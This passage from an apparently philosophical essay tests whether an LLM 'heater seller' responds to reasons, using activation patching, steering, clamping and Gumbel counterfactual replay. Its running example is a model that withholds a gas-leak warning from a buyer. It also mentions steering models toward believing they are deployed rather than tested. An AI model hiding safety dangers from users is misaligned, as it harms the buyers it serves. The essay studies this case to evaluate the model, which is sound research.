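The comparison works only if the strong dose corresponds to some reason. Fred could encounter a real fire. To find an equivalent for the seller, we can measure how far different facts move its activations along v. Suppose an ordinary leak moves them by 1 unit, and the worst fact we can think of, that the heater has already killed two owners, moves them by 3. If the warning first appears at a dose of 3, it is comparable to Fred's response to a raging fire. If it first appears at 12, no fact the seller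 could recognize would put it in that state, so the warning isn't a response to an extreme reason.

La Cava and Tagarelli made a rough conversion of this kind. In models where each extra good deed in the prompt kept having an effect, their common steering strength had the same effect as 1.5 to 8.7 additional deeds, with a median of 2.8. A long prompt could therefore match most of these effects.

If the threshold is within the natural range and the mechanism stays the same, Fischer and Ravizza would presumably count the seller as weakly reactive. They distinguish Fred, whose urge to stay in is strong but resistible, from someone with an irresistible urge, who is not responsible. But they also say that the drastic incentive Fred needs could help us work out when people are blameworthy. An experimenter should therefore report the strength at which the warning appears. Sellers that warn at strengths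 1 and 3 both pass the weak test, but a buyer would be much better off with the one that warns at 1.

### Whether reactivity is all of a piece

Fischer and Ravizza believe that reactivity is "all of a piece". Since the fire would move Fred, they hold that his mechanism can also react to the reason he actually had, his daughter's wedding. By the same argument, a seller that warns at 3 could have warned about the ordinary leak, but that is a lot to infer from one success.

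McKenna criticises Fischer and Ravizza's account on grounds he compares to Mele's. He suggests a stronger condition on reactivity, which could still be weaker than the one on receptivity, though Mele pointed out to him that it is hard to say how much weaker. Requiring the agent to react to more reasons is not enough, as Fischer and Ravizza recognise in setting out receptivity. In McKenna's example, Edwina helps Edward and would have refused only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap, had just sung a Beatles song or had smelled of garlic. Reacting to all three reasons makes her no easier to understand than reacting to one. Similarly, a seller's responses to three arbitrary phrases in its notes would show little about its grasp of danger.

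There is some evidence that language models can make a judgment and not act on it. According to *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models broadly agreed with people about whether patients were responsible for behaviour that harmed their health, but refused to let this affect decisions about care. That may not be a failure of reactivity, since a model could also judge that doctors shouldn't ration treatment by blame. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) bears more directly on whether reactivity is uniform. It examined whether models stick to their own moral judgments when they have an incentive not to, and whether they do so more often when breaking a rule would harm an absent third party. It found no such difference, but it could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more, so the question is still open.

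### Tony and the choice of reasons

Nobody claims that an agent who recognises some reasons must recognise all of them. Tony, for example, is blind only to your pain. But Todd and Tognazzini find it plausible that an agent who recognises one reason of a type will also recognise the others. If a friend admits that he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim but claims to see nothing wrong with breaking one to Jill, we would think that he was being stubborn, or that he had never really understood why it was wrong to break the promise to Jim. We don't need to assume this about a language model, because we can test it on both promises.

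The evidence suggests that we should. Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of phrases that keep the harm fixed and change who suffers it, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. The models judged the harm to others more severely in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and never less severely. Although this is a difference in weight rather than blindness like Tony's, it means that a result about one person's danger doesn't automatically apply to another's.

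Different kinds of reason also have different effects. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to free hostages. They varied the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits, describing the suffering vividly, or making the hostages the model's own family. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the moral rule. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and family ties. In a survey of 132 people, family ties had the largest effect (12.2 points) and benefits the smallest (8.3). A researcher who tested only one kind of reason could easily have ranked the models wrongly.

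Sauter and Schirmer also found steering vectors that make a model more or less sensitive to these changes. Steering with such a vector changes the responsiveness that a guidance-control test is meant to measure, so the steered model's sensitivity doesn't show how responsive the original model was.

For the heater seller, we should first test the reason that was present in the case we are judging. McKenna and Ishtiyaque Haji both suggest varying the agent's background beliefs while keeping the reason the same. We could leave the leak in the notes and change the buyer's plans, the price or the shop's sales targets. Blocked flues and frayed cables should come only after that, followed by reasons of other types, such as a false claim about the heater's age.

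The number of reasons to test depends on how small a blind spot we want to find. If the seller overlooks one kind of danger in ten, a random sample of ten kinds has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of missing all of its blind spots. With thirty kinds, the chance is about 4%. But random sampling would almost certainly miss a blind spot as small as Tony's, which is a single person. The experimenter has to guess where a blind spot might be, for example in dangers that rarely came up in the seller's training or that would cost the shop an expensive sale.

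### Whether language models respond to reasons at all

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would deny that any of these tests could show the seller responding to a reason. He describes a language model as a learned mapping from text to probabilities, followed by a random draw. On this view, the danger variable is about danger only in the way that a thermometer's display is about temperature, because people read it that way. Keshet also says that models fail the conditions of theories like Fischer and Ravizza's, since they do not recognise reasons as reasons or endorse what they produce.

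A functionalist would reply that a state's causal role makes it a recognition of danger. If leaks, blocked flues and frayed cables all produce the state, and the state leads to warnings, lower prices and withdrawals from sale, then it is a recognition of danger, whatever it is made of. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to the system itself.

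But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, and patching can help them study it. Two sellers could give identical replies, one using a danger variable and the other a memorised list, and interventions could in principle tell them apart. Keshet also treats statistical learning and responsiveness to reasons as alternatives, but the first describes how the seller got its weights and the second describes what the resulting process does. His stronger point is that a state might play the whole causal role and still mean nothing to the seller. No patch, steering vector or prompt can test that. Someone who agrees with him can still use the three stages to test which facts change the seller's internal states and which of those states change its reply, but would not call the result a response to reasons.

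## How to check that the mechanism was held fixed

Further measurements can help settle whether a particular patch or steering vector left the heater seller's mechanism in place, which is a narrower question than Keshet's. The four checks below start with the simplest claim about the seller and end with the most demanding. As before, all the numbers for the seller are invented.

### Find a real prompt that gives the same reason

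The experimenter should first write the reason into the notes and run the seller on that prompt without any intervention. For the patch, this prompt already exists, because the copied activation came from it. The seller will probably warn the buyer, as it does with the patch and with steering. If it usually answered "No", like the careless seller, the what-if reading would fail, whatever it did in the patched run.

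The experimenter should compare activations in the layers above the intervention as well as the replies, because different processes can produce the same word. This requires knowing roughly how much those activations normally vary. Suppose we describe the leak in ten wordings, and the later activations from these prompts are 10 units apart on average. The patched run is 12 units from them, the steered run is 31, and the ordinary run with the scratched casing is 25. The patched run looks much like an eleventh wording of the leak. The steered run produces the same reply, but its later activations are further from those of the leak prompts than they would have been without steering.

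Agreement between the patched run and the prompt run shows that the upper layers did roughly what they do when the seller reads about a leak. The patch discards the lower layers' work, so the evidence about those layers comes from the prompt run. A critic who objects to patching because it skips the lower layers should therefore accept this check as decisive, but could fairly add that most of the evidence comes from the prompt run. Anyone who identifies the mechanism with the weights and instructions won't be troubled by a mismatch.

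Sometimes no suitable prompt exists. Researchers steer models towards "deployment" partly because a model may not believe a prompt that says it isn't being tested. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) report in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a prompt can almost never exactly reproduce a steered state. A model has a finite vocabulary and accepts a limited length of text, so its possible prompts produce only finitely many points in the space of activations. Earlier work had shown that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding a mean-difference vector to one of these points has zero probability of producing another, provided that each batch used to make the vector has at least two prompts. An experimenter could choose a vector that forces a match at one word, but the steered and prompted runs would almost surely differ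 at the next.

Requiring an exact match is too strict for this to be a decisive objection to steering. By the same reasoning, two wordings of the leak never produce exactly the same activations, yet nobody would conclude that the seller uses a different mechanism for each. The test should be whether some prompt comes close to producing the steered activations, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. The proof also doesn't account for the rounding of numbers in real models, although their experiments gave similar results in a heavily rounded model.

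Those experiments suggest that near matches may be hard to find. In three models with up to about a billion weights, the researchers tried every word in the vocabulary at each position, looking for the one whose activation matched. This recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations but failed at the first position with steered ones. When they instead took the word with the nearest activation at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and it produced the ordinary reply. They also put up to 64 example exchanges before a request to get the model to imitate the steered behaviour. With 32 or 64 examples it often did, but its activations had moved further from the steered ones. I wouldn't put much weight on that distance alone, because a long prompt changes activations in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. Still, none of these attempts found a prompt that put the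 model into its steered state.

If several clear descriptions of the leak all fail to bring the seller near its steered state, the steered run is evidence that the vector can change the reply, but not of how the seller would respond to a leak. If nobody can supply the reason in a prompt, as may happen with "this is not a test", the what-if reading depends on the other checks and remains less certain.

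Activations in the later layers could match closely even if the mechanism had changed. Liu and Chen tested a measure of how unusual those activations were. Among successful interventions, it scored between 0.57, little better than guessing, and 0.94 at detecting the more visible kinds of planted pathway. Clamping was more reliable because it tests whether the unusual activity affects the answer.

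### Keep later activity within its natural range

For the second check, the experimenter repeats the intervention and clamps the later neurons to the range they show in ordinary runs that end in a warning. Suppose clamping lowers the patched seller's logit difference from +2.4 to +2.2 and the steered seller's from +3.1 to −0.5. If a typical margin on ordinary prompts is 2.5, the Hidden-Pathway Contributions introduced earlier are

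patch: (2.4 − 2.2) / 2.5 = 0.08

steering: (3.1 − (−0.5)) / 2.5 = 1.44

The steered seller's warning depends heavily on neurons active outside their natural range, while the patched seller's warning hardly depends on them. This out-of-range activity adds more to the steered seller's lead than the full size of a typical lead, and without that activity the steered seller would probably answer "No".

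Liu and Chen treat a contribution above 1 as cause for concern, but they did not tune this threshold, so a score of 0.9 is not much more reassuring than 1.1. The clamped logit difference is also worth reporting. If clamping took a weak warning from +0.4 to −0.4, the contribution would be only 0.32, even though the seller's preferred reply had changed.

A steering vector that fails this check at a strength of 1.5 may still pass at 1. Steering at a strength of 1 gave a logit difference of +1.4. If clamping lowers this only to +1.2, the contribution is 0.08, the same as for the patch. The experimenter can then discard the result at 1.5 and keep the one at 1, where the seller still has an 80% chance of giving a warning.

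Defenders and critics of patching and steering both have reason to treat the steered seller's failure as decisive. Defenders argued that the later layers process the changed activation in their usual way, but the warning disappears once we confine those layers to their usual activity. McKenna might disagree, because the hidden pathway is part of the agent even if the agent never uses it. Liu and Chen also accept that unnatural activity may not matter if the claim is only that an intervention can control the model's behaviour.

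A low score is less conclusive, because clamping misses nearly all unnatural combinations of activations in which each neuron stays within its own range. The patch's score of 0.08 therefore rules out one kind of hidden pathway but not others. A high score can also be wrong, because clamping may trigger self-repair, and some of the fall to −0.5 could be a reaction to the clamp.

### Add a reason against warning

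An agent that responds to reasons weighs them against each other, and an intervention may leave the seller unable to do this. We could test this by adding a sentence to the notes saying that someone has removed the burner and sealed the gas inlet, so the heater is now only an ornament. A warning about gas would then be a mistake. We would measure how far the added sentence moves the logit difference, with and without each intervention, and compare the results.

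| Run | Without the burner sentence | With it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak in the notes, no intervention | +3.0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Whole activation patched at the last word | +2.4 | +2.0 | −0.4 |
| Only the danger variable swapped | +2.1 | −1.6 | −3.7 |
| Steered at 1.5 | +3.1 | −0.9 | −4.0 |

The original patch, which did well on the first two checks, fails this one. The copied activation comes from a prompt that doesn't mention the burner, and it overwrites any information the seller had gathered about the burner at the last word. Copying from a leak prompt that also contains the burner sentence would not help, because the seller would already have weighed the two reasons in the source run. Swapping only the danger variable still lets the other reason have an effect, but it requires a trained map, with the problems that brings. The experimenter could also patch earlier, at the words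 about the leak, so that the seller can still take the burner into account at the later words.

There is some evidence that steering leaves other influences intact. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers in keeping with a certain character, such as a narcissist. They then asked whether it would say a new statement and steered it towards or away from that character. Its answers closely followed a simple formula:

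log-odds of an answer in character = a × strength + b + γ × Nᶜ

N is the number of examples, b is the model's starting inclination, and a, γ and c are constants fitted to the results, with c below 1 because each further example counts for less. The steering and evidence terms are added, so examples still had an effect when steering pushed the other way, although the model needed more of them. Across five characters, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities in runs not used to fit it.

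If the heater seller behaves like this, the burner sentence should lower the logit difference by the same amount with and without steering, though the change in the chance of a warning may be very different. When the leak is in the notes and we also steer the seller, its logit difference is +8.1. The burner sentence lowers it to +4.1, but the seller still warns the buyer 98% of the time. Someone who looked only at the replies would conclude that the seller had ignored the sentence, even though it had its full effect on the logit difference.

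Bigelow and colleagues found that the formula held for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for some characters and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others, and that very strong steering no longer had a proportional effect. They fitted the formula to averages over many prompts. None of their tasks gave the model a moral reason.

They interpret steering as changing what the model is inclined to believe before it sees the evidence. So the steered seller is like someone who is suspicious of every heater, and the leak prompt is like a report about this one. We could tell the two apart by adding a sentence that says any report of a leak in these notes refers to a different heater. When the notes mention a leak, the added sentence might move the logit difference from +3.0 back to −2.0. The steered seller has no report to disregard, so its logit difference might stay at +3.1. It would then respond to the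 burner sentence as a seller that had read about a leak would, even though the two aren't in the same position.

Mishra and colleagues dispute the view that prompting and steering are versions of the same thing, because there may be no sequence of examples that reproduces the steered activations. The two findings are compatible if Bigelow's formula describes only how the model answers. So the third check can't replace the first, since a seller might weigh reasons normally while in a state that no prompt would produce.

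A critic who compares the experimenter to Black should take this check seriously, because the whole-activation patch largely fixes the seller's reply, as Black's computer would have fixed Jones's vote. Passing the check answers that objection but not one based on Mary's case, because her implanted preferences also respond to reasons. For Fischer and Ravizza, then, failing the check should be decisive against an experiment, but passing it doesn't settle whether the mechanism stayed the same. Those who identify the mechanism with the rule it follows should give passing more weight, since a sensible version of the rule would include weighing the burner against the danger.

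### Replay the same random draw

A language model usually chooses its words at random according to their probabilities, so a claim about what it would have said can mean two things. An interventional claim is about what happens if we change something and run the model again. For example, if the seller's notes mentioned the leak, it would warn the buyer in about 95% of runs. A counterfactual claim is about a particular run that has already happened, such as whether this buyer would have received a warning if the notes had mentioned the leak. Only the notes change, and everything else about that run stays the same, including the random draws used to choose the words.

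*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. The lowest level is association, which concerns only patterns in what we observe. Intervention is the next level, and counterfactuals are the highest. We can use information from one level to answer questions at that level or below, but generally not above it.

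*Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field, uses a bet to illustrate the difference between interventional and counterfactual effects. Someone offers you $10,000 if you correctly predict a coin toss, and you guess heads and lose. The interventional effect of guessing tails instead of heads is zero, because either guess wins half the time. But this coin landed tails, so guessing tails would have won you the money, and the counterfactual effect is $10,000.

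For the heater seller, the chance of a warning is 0.119 with the scratched casing in the notes (a logit difference of −2.0), 0.953 with the leak (+3.0) and 0.917 with the patch (+2.4).

Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the seller warns the buyer if the draw is below the probability of a warning. In the actual run, the probability was 0.119 and the draw was 0.95, so the buyer got no warning. If we put the leak in the notes and reuse the draw, the probability rises to 0.953 and the seller warns the buyer. In the patched run, the same draw gives no warning, because the probability is only 0.917.

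The patch therefore gives the wrong answer about this buyer, even though it is a good guide to how often the seller warns. Such errors are rare here. Among runs where the seller actually gave no warning, the patch and the rewritten prompt would produce different results about 4% of the time. The steered seller would have warned this buyer with probability 0.957, although clamping showed that its warning depended on unnatural activity. So a correct reply on a particular draw is little evidence that the mechanism is the same.

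In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this for whole passages of text. Their method adds a random number to the score of every possible next word and chooses the word with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, each word is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it. The experimenter can then change the model and reuse the same random numbers. With only two replies, this is equivalent to our rule. A draw of 0.95 corresponds to noise that favours "No" by about 2.9 points, enough to outweigh a lead of 2.4 for "Yes" but not a lead of 3.0.

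If nobody recorded the noise, the method can sample values that would have produced the observed text. When only the prompt changes, recording the noise is simple enough. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes storing it, changing the target score for a piece of student writing, and replaying the noise to get a new version close to the original.

The probabilities alone don't determine what would have happened in a particular run. Suppose the software used our rule for ordinary notes but, whenever it detected a patch or a leak in the notes, gave a warning if the draw was above 1 minus the probability. Every probability would be unchanged, yet a draw of 0.95 would produce a warning in the patched run as well. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two models can give the same probabilities under every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals. They chose the Gumbel method partly because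 it is simple and has precedents in research on human choice. It also has a sensible property that *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) calls counterfactual stability. If a change increases the odds of the chosen word relative to another word, the model can't switch to that other word. For claims about a real reply, though, the experimenter should use the rule the software actually followed.

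Holding the noise fixed can also reveal an intervention's side effects. Ravfogel and colleagues had a model continue the first five words of randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences, then changed the model and regenerated the continuations with the same noise. Even steering, which should have been irrelevant to most of these sentences, changed the continuations considerably, partly because one different word changes the context for all the words after it. For the same reason, counterfactual claims about a long reply are more doubtful than claims about its first word.

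### Whether guidance control needs the stronger claim

Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility does not need counterfactual claims in this strict sense, even though it starts from an action that has already happened and *Theoretical Impediments* describes counterfactuals as building blocks of legal and moral reasoning. Fischer and Ravizza hold fixed the *kind* of mechanism that produced the action and ask what it would do in other scenarios. Choosing words at random is part of the seller's kind of mechanism, but the draw of 0.95 is an accident of one run. The same kind of mechanism would have operated if the draw had been 0.40.

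One could object that weak reactivity requires a scenario in which the agent does otherwise *because of* the reason. A single warning with the leak in the notes doesn't establish this, because the seller sometimes warns buyers about heaters with scratched casings. On a draw of 0.05, it would have warned the buyer with or without the leak. So it might seem that we have to fix the draw to find a scenario in which the leak made the difference.

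The probabilities guarantee that there are scenarios in which the leak determines whether the seller warns. The seller warns in 95.3% of runs with the leak and 11.9% without it. Even if every run that produced a warning without the leak also produced one with it, the leak would still make the difference in about 83% of runs, whatever rule turns the draws into replies. Guidance control needs only one such scenario for reactivity, so the interventional claim is enough, as long as the mechanism stayed the same and the seller was responding to danger. The fourth check tests neither condition, so it can't settle the dispute between defenders and critics of patching.

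The draw does matter for other questions about responsibility. If the buyer is poisoned and asks whether more complete notes would have prevented it, the answer depends on what would have happened in that run. Carolina Sartorio's account may also need the draw, because it concerns the actual causes of an action. With a draw of 0.95, the missing leak sentence made a difference to the seller's "No", but at 0.97 the seller would have answered "No" either way.

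### What each result permits

| Check | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Real prompt | The seller doesn't warn when it reads about the leak | The what-if reading fails for this leak, though the seller might still act on a danger it had registered |
| Real prompt | The seller warns, and later activations are close to those of the intervened run | The upper layers are probably doing what they do for a real leak |
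| Real prompt | The seller warns, but later activations are far apart | The prompt result stands, and the intervention is weak support for it |
| Real prompt | Nobody can find a prompt that supplies the reason | The intervention can affect the reply, but how the seller would respond to the reason is still uncertain |
| Clamping | The warning disappears | The result probably depends on a hidden pathway, so try a weaker intervention |
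| Clamping | The warning remains | No sign of neurons outside their range, but unnatural combinations are possible |
| Opposing reason | It has much less effect than usual | The intervention has largely fixed the reply and can't show how the seller weighs reasons |
| Opposing reason | It has its usual effect | The intervention leaves this weighing intact, but the mechanism could still be different |
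| Same draw | The patch and the real prompt give the same reply | The patch is right about this reply, if the software used the assumed rule |
| Same draw | They give different replies | The patch is wrong about this reply but may still be right about how often the seller warns |
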